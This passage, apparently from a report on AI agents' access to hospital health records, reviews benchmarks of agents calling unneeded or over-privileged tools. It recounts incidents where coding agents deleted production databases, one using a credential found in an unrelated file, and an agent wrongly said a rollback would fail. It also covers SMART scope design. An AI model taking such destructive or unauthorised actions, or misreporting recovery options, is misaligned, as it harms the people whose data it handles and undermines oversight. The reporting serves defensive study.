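If training has led a model to act as though a missing fact were nine times as bad as a needless lookup, its threshold for a lookup is a 10% chance that the information matters. A refill agent with that threshold would open the clinicians' notes if it saw a 15% chance that they mattered. Zhang and colleagues offer this only as an interpretation, and nobody has shown that models compute anything like it. But it fits the effect of vague wording, which makes more tools look relevant. It also suggests why Claude Opus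 4.8 might have missed necessary calls, since a high threshold excludes needed tools along with unneeded ones.

Two of their other experiments are relevant to how broad a role should be. In one, they gave agents a list of permitted tools. When the list matched the task exactly, almost all the extra calls disappeared. When it included spare tools, extra calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of spares, while agents completed about as much of the task as before. In the other experiment, they increased the number of tools available to the agent. Extra calls rose until there were 24 tools and then levelled off, apparently because the tools added later came from unrelated areas. An agent handling prescription refills is unlikely to use a hotel-booking tool. It is more likely to use spare tools that concern the same patient, and a clinical role includes many of these.

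Telling agents to access only the minimum data lowered the ratio from 1.72 to 1.18, but they called only 86% of the tools they needed, compared with 95% under an exact list. Asking them to justify each planned call gave slightly worse results, because they tended to treat a stated reason as permission. Asking them to delete the calls they could not justify worked better, though it also removed a modest number of needed calls.

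### Choosing a stronger tool than necessary

Surplus access can also give an agent a more powerful way to do its task. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents use this more powerful way. Its 544 scenarios cover eight domains, including healthcare. Each scenario gives the agent six tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with broader access, wider effects or a way around normal checks. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that any of the six could do the job alone, so an agent never needed a stronger tool.

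Each weaker tool failed on the first call with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and worked on the second. The stronger tools always worked. An agent had up to five turns, and a scenario counted against it if it used a stronger tool before trying all three weaker ones.

By this measure, six of the eleven models chose too strong a tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, did so in 64.9%, GPT-5.2 in 9.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2.6%. In the healthcare scenarios, the leading models did so less often (3.1% for GPT-5.2 and 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6), but Qwen3-8B's rate was almost the same, at 64.6%.

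Most of these choices followed a failure. GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after one weaker tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. In one example, a user asked an agent to enrol a student in a biology course, and the usual enrolment tool returned a temporary error. Without retrying it or trying either of the other two ordinary tools, the agent switched to an administrator's tool that forced the entry through and bypassed the normal checks.

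A later experiment removed the tool failures. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 56.6% when the weaker tools failed at first. This matters in a clinic because record systems time out. If the refill agent's laboratory tool fails and the agent has only its three permissions, it can retry or pass the request to a nurse. With a medical assistant's full role, it could instead search the clinicians' notes for the missing potassium result and might copy an old one.

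Ordinary safety training did not reliably keep models from choosing more powerful tools than their tasks needed. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. Both became far less willing to cause harm, but one still chose too powerful a tool in 62.5% of scenarios, down from 68.8%, and the other's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing a harmful request and choosing the least powerful tool that can meet a legitimate one seem to be separate skills. Training aimed specifically at the second skill cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

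In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in leading models. Their agents worked with email, online shopping and files, and chose from skills, which are written guides that describe a kind of task and its limits. When asked to pick the narrowest skill sufficient for the task, Claude Opus 4.7 failed in 35.5% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 51.2%. When given a skill and asked to pick tools within its limits, Claude Opus 4.7 failed in 47.4% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 62.5%.

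The gap between the two benchmarks comes at least partly from their design. ToolPrivBench offers six tools, often with names that reveal which are powerful. Li and colleagues offered 56 or more, and deliberately made the broader ones easier to use by requiring fewer details. They also counted any tool outside the reference set as excessive, which probably includes some plain mistakes. Neither design is obviously closer to an EHR, but a large role looks more like the long, overlapping list. A low score on ToolPrivBench is therefore weak evidence that a model will be careful with a hospital's full set of tools.

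### Showing agents how powerful each tool is

An agent can hardly prefer the least powerful tool if it can't tell which one that is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models in October. They added a short note to each tool's description, giving the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. Nothing prevented the agent from ignoring the notes.

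The notes lowered the benchmark's rate of excessive choices on seven of the eight models. The largest drop was 19.3 percentage points, on Qwen3.5-397B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at 1.5% and had almost no room to improve. Notes of the same length about response times did not lower the rate on any model, so the content of the notes mattered, not just the added text. On DeepSeek-v3.2, these irrelevant notes raised the rate by 12.1 points, which shows that incidental wording can also shift an agent's choices.

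ToolPrivBench does not count the use of a stronger tool if the agent has already tried each weaker one once, even though the weaker ones would have worked on a second try. Parkinson and colleagues counted these delayed choices separately, and including them removes much of the apparent gain. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B. The runs missing from each row ended without completing the task.

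| What the agent received | Used a stronger tool too early | Used one after trying every weaker tool | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither notes nor instruction | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to use the least privilege | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% |

The notes alone only delayed most of the agents' early use of stronger tools. The instruction was more effective, probably because it also advised agents to retry at the same level of privilege. Even with both, Qwen3.5-397B used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than a third of scenarios. Because of delayed choices, ToolPrivBench's headline rates also understate how often some models use stronger tools. Without the notes or the instruction, Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on the official measure but used a stronger tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

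By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried each weaker tool once in most scenarios, met three errors, then stopped and reported the problem, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. As a result, it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. The least-privilege instruction raised this to 32.0%, mainly by encouraging it to retry. Stopping after an error is reasonable for a refill agent that can hand a request to a nurse. But a clinic that got most of its refill requests back this way would soon turn the agent off or look for a less cautious one.

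The notes in this experiment were also better than a hospital could expect to have, because their costs perfectly separated the stronger tools from the weaker ones in every scenario. In a smaller test on two models, randomising 30% of the costs preserved most of the benefit, so the notes need not be exact. But an agent that follows accurate notes will also follow false ones, so a hospital would have to protect them from tampering. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that visible privilege can be added to enforcement with little effort but cannot replace it.

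### Relying on restraint

Given the results for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a hospital has a stronger case than it had with older models for picking the most careful model, instructing it well and giving it an ordinary role. Newer models may do better again, but restraint measured in one setting may not carry over to another. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding products harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, and recorded actions that went beyond the request. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product around it. The product that asked before continuing had the lowest rates, although the products differed in other ways too.

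Qu and colleagues also found that stating an agent's permissions in a test prompt can make the agent less likely to exceed them. Claude Code never exceeded its permissions in the paired scenarios when the prompt spelled them out. When they deleted that passage and changed nothing else, it exceeded them in 17.1% of the scenarios. A clinician who types "sort out Mrs Patel's refill" does not specify what the agent is permitted to do, so a hospital that tests its agent with prompts that do may get much better results than it will see in use.

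Average rates can mislead in both directions. Three models made needless identity lookups on 0.3% to 1.3% of plain requests. At a hypothetical clinic handling 50,000 refill requests a year, that would be 150 to 650 lookups, most of which would do little harm. But someone who wants the data can try different wordings until one works, so the relevant figure for security is the rate under the most effective wording, which was 43% or more for those models.

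When an agent lacks a permission, the EHR rejects the call regardless of the wording, the model or any earlier errors. Every unnecessary call counted in *Accessed, never disclosed* and ToolPrivBench used a tool the task didn't need, so an exact list of permitted tools would have blocked them all, including those by the least careful models. An agent's own restraint is still useful because few lists will match every request exactly. For an agent that answers open-ended questions, restraint may be the main protection within a patient's chart. But the experiments give a hospital little reason to grant a permission the task doesn't need and trust the agent not to use it.

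## Agent data-loss incidents outside healthcare

Those experiments used simulated tools, so no real records were at risk. Software companies have since lost real data. The best-documented case was at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car-rental firms. Its founder and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts of what went wrong.

### PocketOS, April 2026

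In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, describes an agent working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before they reach customers. The agent, which came with the code editor Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch because a key or login did not match what the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a customer's data.

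To do that, it needed an access token, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single delete request. The volume turned out to hold the live production database that customers depended on, and Railway stored its volume-level backups in the same place. The request deleted both in nine seconds.

Crane's account places the deletion on Friday, April 24, 2026, although news coverage has been unclear about the date. Crane wrote on a Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon, and mentioned a Railway promotion on April 23, "the day before our incident". The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives April 24.

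Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, the addresses customers use to reach the software. But Railway's programming interface accepted the token for every operation, including deleting live volumes. Crane says Railway's token-creation process gave no warning of this, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known.

The two companies disagree about how avoidable this was. Crane calls every Railway token "effectively root", after the computer account with unrestricted access. In Railway's own write-up, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to a single workspace, or to a single project and environment. PocketOS had a token that covered its whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way through the token screens gave more access than the work required.

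Each is partly right. Railway let customers limit where a token worked but not which operations it could perform. Its *Public API* documentation still listed the same token types in December 2026. A token limited to PocketOS's live environment could presumably still have deleted the live database, even if it was created only to manage domains there.

A job role could also have prevented the deletion. If Railway had offered a "domain manager" role, the delete request would have failed. The PocketOS incident is good evidence for limiting credentials by operation, but it does not show that roles are worse than lists of named actions, because an account-wide token is closer to a borrowed login than to a role.

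Nobody gave the agent this token, so careful role design would also have missed the problem. An administrator who listed the agent's permissions that morning would probably have left the token out. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with the permissions it holds, which in this case included every permission attached to any credential it could find. A hospital could give a refill agent three harmless tools and still expose the whole record system if the agent can also read files and run commands on a machine where someone has saved an administrator's token.

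Railway also offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens, keeps no token file on the computer and provides a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse those tools, and one with a command line can bypass them if it finds another token. Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

#### What PocketOS got back

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

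Railway then recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's April 27 post reporting the recovery and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back. The likely source was the offsite "disaster backups" that Railway keeps even for customers who set up none of their own, though Abdelwahab does not say so explicitly. PocketOS had a chaotic weekend and much repair work but apparently no permanent loss of its database, so accounts that stop at the deletion overstate the harm.

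#### What Railway changed

Before the incident, volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. A reply to sungkhum in the Railway support forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms this. On May 1, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that API deletions would also wait 48 hours. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review its token screens. In August, an automated reply in another forum thread, *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), told a customer that nobody could shorten the window. This strengthens the protection because an agent could bypass a delay that its own token could cancel.

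Some of the original weaknesses remained at the end of the year. According to Railway's *Backups* page, wiping a volume still deletes all its backups. On its *Access groups* page, Railway warns customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. Its sign-in guidance for agents recommends using the narrowest token that is sufficient for the task. However, when users approve an app's access, they mainly choose between viewer, member and admin levels, which are effectively roles.

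#### Written rules and the "confession"

Crane says that Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both warned the agent against destructive commands. When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

Crane calls the agent's explanation a confession, and the press gave it much attention. It is weak evidence about the cause, because the model generated it after the event in reply to a pointed question. The sequence of calls is more informative. When the agent met an obstacle, it turned to something more powerful, as agents often did in the tool-failure experiments, and no written rule stopped the request. Crane's conclusion that enforcement has to be built into the interface and the token system follows from that sequence, even if the agent's explanation is unreliable.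 Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, an agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr. Lemkin was trying out the platform and posting about it. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", a ban on changes to the live system, when the agent deleted the data. According to Dhaka Stream, the data covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

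The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote afterwards that the company was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. Users would have had little need for this mode if software had enforced the freeze.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's July 18 post saying that the rollback had worked, and The Stack quotes Replit documentation under which a rollback includes database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent and started again from scratch, a temporary loss could have become permanent. He told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such a statement. After an incident, a hospital should have a person check its backups directly, whatever the agent reports about them.

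Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that Replit had started over the weekend to separate development and production databases automatically. This separation is a permission limit on which data the agent can change, rather than which operations it can perform. A coding agent regularly creates and deletes tables as it works, so it would be nearly useless with a token that didn't allow deletion. Because the same command is routine in a test database and disastrous in a live one, the permission has to depend on the database.

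### Amazon's Kiro outage, December 2025

The *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers of its cloud business, AWS, use. According to a Reuters summary of the report carried by The Standard, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the AI tools reportedly had the permissions of a human operator, and no second person had to review their changes. Amazon accepts that access controls failed but disputes that Kiro was to blame.

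In a public reply, Amazon blamed user error, specifically "a misconfigured role", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It did not say whether Kiro had deleted the environment. The event affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second such outage "entirely false".

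In both accounts of the Kiro outage, somebody had a role that allowed too much, so it hardly matters for access control which side is right. Amazon reasonably argues that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, which is also a reason to tighten a role before giving it to an agent. Of the three cases, this is the closest to a hospital assigning an agent an existing job role. After the outage, Amazon began requiring peer review for production access.

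### Which controls would have helped

Nobody can rerun these incidents, so the entries below are judgements based on the published accounts.

| Control | PocketOS | Replit | AWS and Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token or role limited by operation | Would have stopped this request | Would have stopped it, if the limit covered live data only | Would probably have stopped it |
| Separate test and live systems | Would have stopped it, if live tokens were out of the agent's reach | Would have stopped it | Unclear, as the task may have needed live access |
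| Confirmation outside the model | Would probably have stopped it | Would probably have stopped it | Would probably have stopped it |
| Delayed deletion | Would have cut it to a short outage | Rollback did a similar job | Unclear |
| Separate backups | Probably saved the data, but slowly | Rollback recovered the data | Little help, since nobody reported lost data |

Confirmation does well in the table, but a lot depends on its form. Crane wants a step that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. However, an agent can type the name itself. Approval by message works only if the agent cannot access the inbox or phone that receives the request and the person reads the request before agreeing. Someone who approves a hundred harmless requests a day may well approve a harmful one without reading it.

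Delayed deletion and separate backups work without anyone having to predict which request will be harmful, and they also protect against human mistakes. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a later guide for users of a common type of database, says that volume backups do not protect against deleting the volume, and recommends regular copies stored elsewhere. It also advises customers to practise a restore and note how long it took and how old the copy was. With a daily offsite copy, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings, instead of three months of them, while it waited for Railway.

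A cap on requests would not have prevented the data loss at PocketOS, because the agent needed only one request to cause it. Railway allows customers on its Pro plan 10,000 requests an hour.

Poor backup design turned a bad deletion at PocketOS into a crisis, so permissions were not the main failure in every respect. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed a live website and its database after its user, Alexey Grigorev, made a setup mistake on a new laptop. AWS helped restore the data, and Grigorev admitted he had relied on the agent too much. An agent that manages servers sometimes has to remove one, so permitting fewer actions might have changed little. A person reviewing the plan could have caught the error.

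An agent can also act on the wrong target. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. An agent that tidies folders needs permission to delete files, so the useful limit is on which folders it can reach.

### Why these reports give no base rate

In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) covered the reported loss of the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI agents.

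A hospital cannot use a count like that to estimate how likely an incident is, because nobody knows how many times agents ran without one. The 188 cases would mean a rate of about one in 53,000 if they came from 10 million runs, but about one in 53 million if they came from 10 billion. The count is also uncertain, because many companies never publish their losses, while a founder's angry post with a striking "confession" gets worldwide coverage. Human engineers also delete live databases, and these reports don't include how often that happens.

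Even deciding which incidents to count is difficult. Fortune reports that internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times* first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, the reference to AI no longer appeared by the time Amazon met to discuss the incidents. Amazon says only one of them involved AI, and that AI was not the cause. A database of agent failures might include or omit all of these incidents depending on which version its editors saw.

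Incident-monitor entries can also preserve early mistakes. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But the 30 hours in Crane's post refer to the time since the deletion, and PocketOS's customers were already working again by then, with gaps in their data.

These reports are still useful for finding missing controls. One well-described case is enough to show that a forgotten token can be used to delete a company's live data. However, a hospital cannot determine from one case how much to spend on preventing such a deletion compared with its other risks.

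### Deleted databases and wrong entries in patient records

A refill agent is unlikely to destroy a hospital's records the way the Cursor agent destroyed PocketOS's database. Clinical systems commonly keep the earlier version when someone changes an entry, and they restrict who can delete anything. An agent that works through an EHR's ordinary functions requests changes to individual records and usually has no way to delete the disk that stores them. The risk is greater in the hospital's IT department, where an agent that manages servers or the reporting database could repeat the PocketOS deletion almost exactly.

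For clinical agents, the closer comparison is many ordinary actions that are wrong. Suppose the refill agent has the medical assistant's full role and finds that a patient's medication list disagrees with the pharmacy's. The agent might try to fix this mismatch, which is much like the one at PocketOS, by editing the list. If it took the disagreement for a clinic-wide fault, it might also edit other patients' lists. If it changed 2,000 of them before anyone noticed, and a nurse needed five minutes to check each one, the repair would take about 167 hours.

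The old versions would still exist, but recovery would not be simple. Restoring the entire record system to the previous day would erase every genuine result, order and note that staff had entered since. Railway's guide suggests a better method for a database with some corrupted rows. An earlier copy is restored alongside the live one, and only the affected rows are copied back. A hospital could do something similar, provided its audit log separates the agent's edits from those of staff. Someone would also have to check whether a clinician had already prescribed based on a wrong entry.

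Wrong entries are also harder to notice. Crane discovered the deletion and contacted Railway within minutes because a missing database is obvious. A wrong dose on a medication list looks like any other dose and may stay there until the patient's next visit. If the error surfaces after three months, a 48-hour recovery window will already have expired.

Protection against deletion may not cover overwriting. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a live database volume on Railway. According to a reply on the forum, the 48-hour window covered deleted volumes but not volumes the customer had wiped. This safeguard was only days old and had been designed around the previous accident.

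Messages and cancellations are harder to undo. Staff can send a correction to a message about a test result, but the patient may already have read the original. They can restore a cancelled appointment, but by then another patient may have the slot, or the first may have stayed at home. The nearest equivalent to delayed deletion would be to hold an agent's outgoing messages and cancellations for, say, half an hour, so that staff could stop a bad batch. The delay would be a problem for urgent messages.

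A cap on the number of actions can't stop a single disastrous request, but it is much more useful here because the harm grows with each wrong action. A clinic that handles 50,000 refill requests a year gets about 200 per working day, or 25 an hour, so a cap of 60 changes an hour would rarely interfere with normal work. Without a cap, an agent making one change a second could make 3,600 in an hour.

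Limits on which operations an agent can perform apply most directly to clinical software. With only its three permissions, the refill agent could not edit medication lists, message patients or cancel appointments. PocketOS could not have obtained a token with comparable limits from Railway in April 2026. Whether a hospital can issue one depends on which operations its EHR's interface treats as separate.

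## How health-record interfaces list permissions: FHIR and SMART scopes

In the FHIR standard, a laboratory result is a resource of type Observation, a diagnosis is a Condition and a prescription is a MedicationRequest. A companion standard, SMART, specifies how an app gets an access token for these resources. The token's permissions are SMART scopes, short text strings that name a resource type and the operations the app may perform on it. A SMART scope can let an app read prescriptions without letting it write them, unlike Railway's tokens, which could not separate managing web domains from deleting a database.

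### The parts of a scope

The scope `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` lets an app read and search one patient's laboratory results. It has all four parts that HL7's *Smart App Launch Implementation Guide* defines:

| Part | In this example | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | `patient` | Whose data the app can reach |
| Resource type | `Observation` | The kind of record |
| Letters | `rs` | The operations allowed |
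| Filter (optional) | `category=laboratory` | Which records of that kind |

A full filter also includes the web address of the code list that defines "laboratory", which the examples here leave out.

The prefix `patient` limits the app to a single patient's data. The prefix `user` lets the app reach any data the signed-in user can access. The prefix `system` applies when no user is involved, and lets the app reach whatever data the hospital has approved for it.

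The letters stand for create, read, update, delete and search, and must appear in that order (`cruds`). Reading fetches a record that the app can already identify, while searching finds records that match given criteria. The fixed order prevents servers from misreading permissions written for version 1 of SMART, which used whole words. A server that took `.read` as a string of letters might pick out `r` and `d` and grant permission to delete.

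Version 1 had only two kinds of access, `.read` and `.write`. An app that only needed to add records could also change and delete them, because `.write` is equivalent to `cud` in the new notation. Version 1 also had no filters. The Argonaut Project, an industry group that drafts FHIR specifications, began revising SMART in 2020, partly so that an app could request "all vital signs" instead of "all observations", according to an early draft of HL7's *SMART App Launch*.

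Scopes combine as a union, because each one grants access and none takes any away. An app with `patient/Condition.rs` and `patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs` can read both diagnoses and allergies. One broad scope can therefore cancel the filter on a narrower one. If a token includes the laboratory scope above and `patient/Observation.rs`, the app can read every observation. An administrator has to check the whole list of scopes for this reason.

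### From authorisation to answer

Suppose a clinician starts the refill agent from inside a patient's chart. In Epic's version of the process, the agent's app gets its data as follows:

1. The EHR opens the app and gives it a one-time launch token, which ties the request to the clinician's session.
2. The app sends the launch token to the EHR's authorisation server, with its own client number and the scopes it wants.
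3. If the server approves, it returns a one-time code.
4. The app exchanges the code for an access token. The reply also states which scopes the server granted, which patient's chart is open and how long the token lasts (54 minutes in Epic's example).
5. The app requests the patient's potassium results and attaches the access token.
6. The server checks the token and either returns the results or refuses.

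The scope string `patient/Observation.rs` is the same for every patient, and the server supplies the patient's number in step 4. HL7 requires a server that grants a `patient` scope to establish which patient it applies to. A token can therefore confine the agent to the one chart it is working on, which an ordinary job role cannot do.

However, a refill request may arrive at night, when no clinician has a chart open. An agent that starts work by itself normally connects as a backend service and uses `system` scopes. In the hypothetical clinic with 8,000 patients, changing `patient/Observation.rs` to `system/Observation.rs` could expand the agent's access from one patient's observations to those of all 8,000. The scope does not restrict the agent further, but the clinic can do so in its own settings.

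The scopes a server grants may also differ from those the app requested. In HL7's example, an app asks to read and write a patient's allergies. The server might grant only read access, or access to everything in the patient's record. HL7 advises that apps check the scopes they receive.

During the development of SMART version 2, Mandel (2021), in *SMARTv2 Epic Endpoint*, asked an Epic test server for permission to read and search observations. The token that came back listed permission to create vital signs, which Mandel had not requested. It omitted permission to search, but searching for vital signs still worked. This early test is weak evidence about Epic's current software, but it shows that a hospital should test what a token can do as well as read its scopes.

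### Scopes and the permissions underneath

A scope cannot give an app more access than the person or policy behind it. Let *s₁* to *sₙ* be the sets of permissions in the granted scopes, and let *U* be the permissions of the user who approved the app. The app's effective access is:

E = (*s₁* ∪ *s₂* ∪ … ∪ *sₙ*) ∩ *U*

For a backend service, *U* is the policy the hospital has set for that client. If a nurse who cannot prescribe gives an app permission to create prescriptions, the server should refuse when the app tries to create one.

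This intersection makes scopes useful even in a hospital that keeps broad job roles. The hospital can leave a doctor's role unchanged and give the doctor's agent a few narrow scopes, so the agent gets only the access that both the role and the scopes allow. The user's own access and a hospital-approved list of reads limit OpenAI's Epic plugin in much the same way.

The scope `user/*.cruds`, by contrast, covers every operation on every type of data the user can access, because the asterisk stands for every resource type. The union in the formula then includes everything the interface offers, and only *U* limits the app. The agent therefore receives the clinician's whole role, as it would with a borrowed login.

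SMART provides a notation for scopes but not for *U*, the underlying permissions. HL7 leaves those to each EHR's own access-control software, so agents with identical scopes at two hospitals may have different access. An auditor who sees only the scopes knows the upper limit of an agent's access but not its actual access.

The missing notation also causes a clinical problem. When an app tries to write something the user isn't allowed to write, the server can return an explicit refusal. When the app searches, the server may instead report success and leave out records the user isn't allowed to see. Suppose a hospital hides a patient's psychiatric drug from some staff. A refill agent working under one of their accounts could receive a medication list that omits the drug, with no sign that anything is missing, and might then draft a prescription that interacts with it.

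### The refill agent's scopes

The refill agent's three permissions translate into three scopes:

| What the agent needs to do | Scope |
|---|---|
| View the medication list | `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` |
| View laboratory results | `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` |
| Create a draft prescription | `patient/MedicationRequest.c?status=draft` |

The scopes leave out `u` and `d`, so the agent cannot change or delete a prescription, including its own draft. If it makes a mistake, a clinician has to discard the draft. That is a small inconvenience compared with the risk of an agent editing signed prescriptions.

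Suppose an EHR offers all five operations on 30 resource types. `user/*.cruds` then covers 150 combinations of operation and type for each patient, or 1.2 million across the clinic's 8,000 patients. The refill agent's scopes let it create, read and search prescriptions, and read and search laboratory results, which makes five combinations for one patient. The clinician's own permissions would reduce the 1.2 million, but probably not to anything near five.

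Broad scopes are easy to request by accident. One of HL7's own examples lists the scope `patient/*.cruds` for an app whose goal is to read all of a patient's data, but that scope also permits creating, changing and deleting data. The scope `patient/*.rs` would be enough for reading and searching.

The asterisk in `patient/*.rs` includes resource types that the server adds later. HL7 gives the example of a patient who approves an app when the server holds only basic details such as names and addresses. If the server later adds genetic data, the approval covers that too. Someone who lists resource types by name has to approve each addition, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a system should deny whatever it does not list. The difference matters a lot for an app that can renew its access for months, but hardly at all for a token that expires in 54 minutes.

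The laboratory scope is still broader than a single refill needs. To renew lisinopril, the agent needs potassium and kidney results, but the scope also includes pregnancy tests, HIV tests and everything else the laboratory reports. A filter on the test's code could limit the agent to potassium, but it could not then check liver results for a patient on a different drug. The clinic would have to set the filter for each request or include the tests for every drug the agent handles.

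The medication scope, by contrast, may be too narrow. Epic's *By Interface Type*, a public list of the company's interfaces, describes MedicationRequest as a summary of the orders placed for a patient. Another resource, MedicationStatement, also covers drugs that patients report taking. An agent limited to orders might miss a potassium supplement bought without a prescription, which matters for a patient on lisinopril. The resources that contain the full medication list vary by EHR, so the clinic would have to check before choosing the scopes.

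### What the grammar cannot express

HL7 uses a blood-pressure app to illustrate one gap in SMART scopes. The app can request `patient/Observation.c` to add new readings, but this scope also lets it add any other kind of observation, such as a laboratory result. Limiting the scope to vital signs would narrow it considerably, though the app could still add temperatures and heart rates.

Limiting the refill agent to drafts also depends on a filter. Filters use FHIR's search parameters, the fields software can search records by. Prescriptions have a `status` parameter that can be set to "draft", so `patient/MedicationRequest.c?status=draft` fits the grammar. But HL7's examples of filters all apply to reading and searching, and this one applies to creating a record. The server would have to check whether the new prescription matches the filter. A server that can't do this might refuse the scope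 or grant plain `patient/MedicationRequest.c`, which does not limit the agent to drafts.

If an agent has the scope `patient/MedicationRequest.u?status=draft`, the server could check the status before the update, after it, or both. If it checks only before, the agent could open a draft and change its status to active. Before granting an agent that scope, a hospital would need to know when its EHR checks the status.

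SMART scopes cannot limit dose or quantity, because FHIR's standard search parameters for prescriptions include the drug, date and status, but not the dose or number of tablets. A filter could limit the agent to lisinopril, but could not stop it from drafting 400 mg instead of 40. A scope also cannot compare two records, for example to require that the new dose match the last one. Enforcing these limits requires separate software that checks the arguments of each call.

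SMART scope syntax also cannot limit the number of calls. An agent permitted to create one draft can create a thousand, unless its token expires or another control stops it first.

HL7 considers several kinds of filter experimental, even where a server supports them. These include filters that refer to a named set of codes, such as all the codes for diabetes tests, and filters that depend on data in a linked record, such as the patient's date of birth. A hospital that wanted to limit an agent to blood-pressure drugs would probably want to use a named set, so it would rely on a feature that few systems may handle the same way.

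FHIR also has named operations beyond creating, reading, updating, deleting and searching. For example, `$everything` returns all the records connected with a patient, and Epic's list includes `$book` for booking an appointment. None of the five letters used in SMART scopes stands for these operations, so each EHR has to decide what permission an app needs to use them. A scheduling agent's most important action may therefore have no scope of its own.

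### What US rules require and what vendors support

A scope only helps if the EHR supports it. US Core is HL7's set of FHIR requirements for American health software, and EHRs that want US certification must support the scopes it marks as required. In the current draft for version 10, HL7's *SMART on FHIR Obligations and Capabilities* requires scopes for reading and searching 30 resource types, along with eight filtered scopes:

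- **Condition:** health concerns, diagnoses from a visit, and items on the problem list.
- **Observation:** laboratory results, vital signs, social history, surveys, and social factors that affect health.

The draft also recommends a filter for clinical notes. Its required scopes are based on HTI-1, a US certification rule that calls for filters by category on Condition and Observation.

A scope filtered by category covers every record in that category, including records that also belong to other categories. If a hospital files a drug screen as both a laboratory result and social history, an app with access to either category can read it.

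US Core covers both of the refill agent's reading scopes, including the laboratory filter, but not the draft prescription. It requires only scopes for reading and searching, and none of them filters prescriptions. A developer can expect the two reading scopes to work in any certified EHR, but has to ask each vendor how the agent can create a draft and whether the EHR will stop it from creating anything else.

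The rules also place more obligations on EHRs than on apps. Certified systems must support the narrow scopes, but HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* only recommends that apps limit their requests to what they need. Servers must let users approve some requested scopes and decline others, but HL7 notes that people often choose "select all" when they can. A hospital that wants narrow access therefore has to insist on it when installing an app.

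#### Epic

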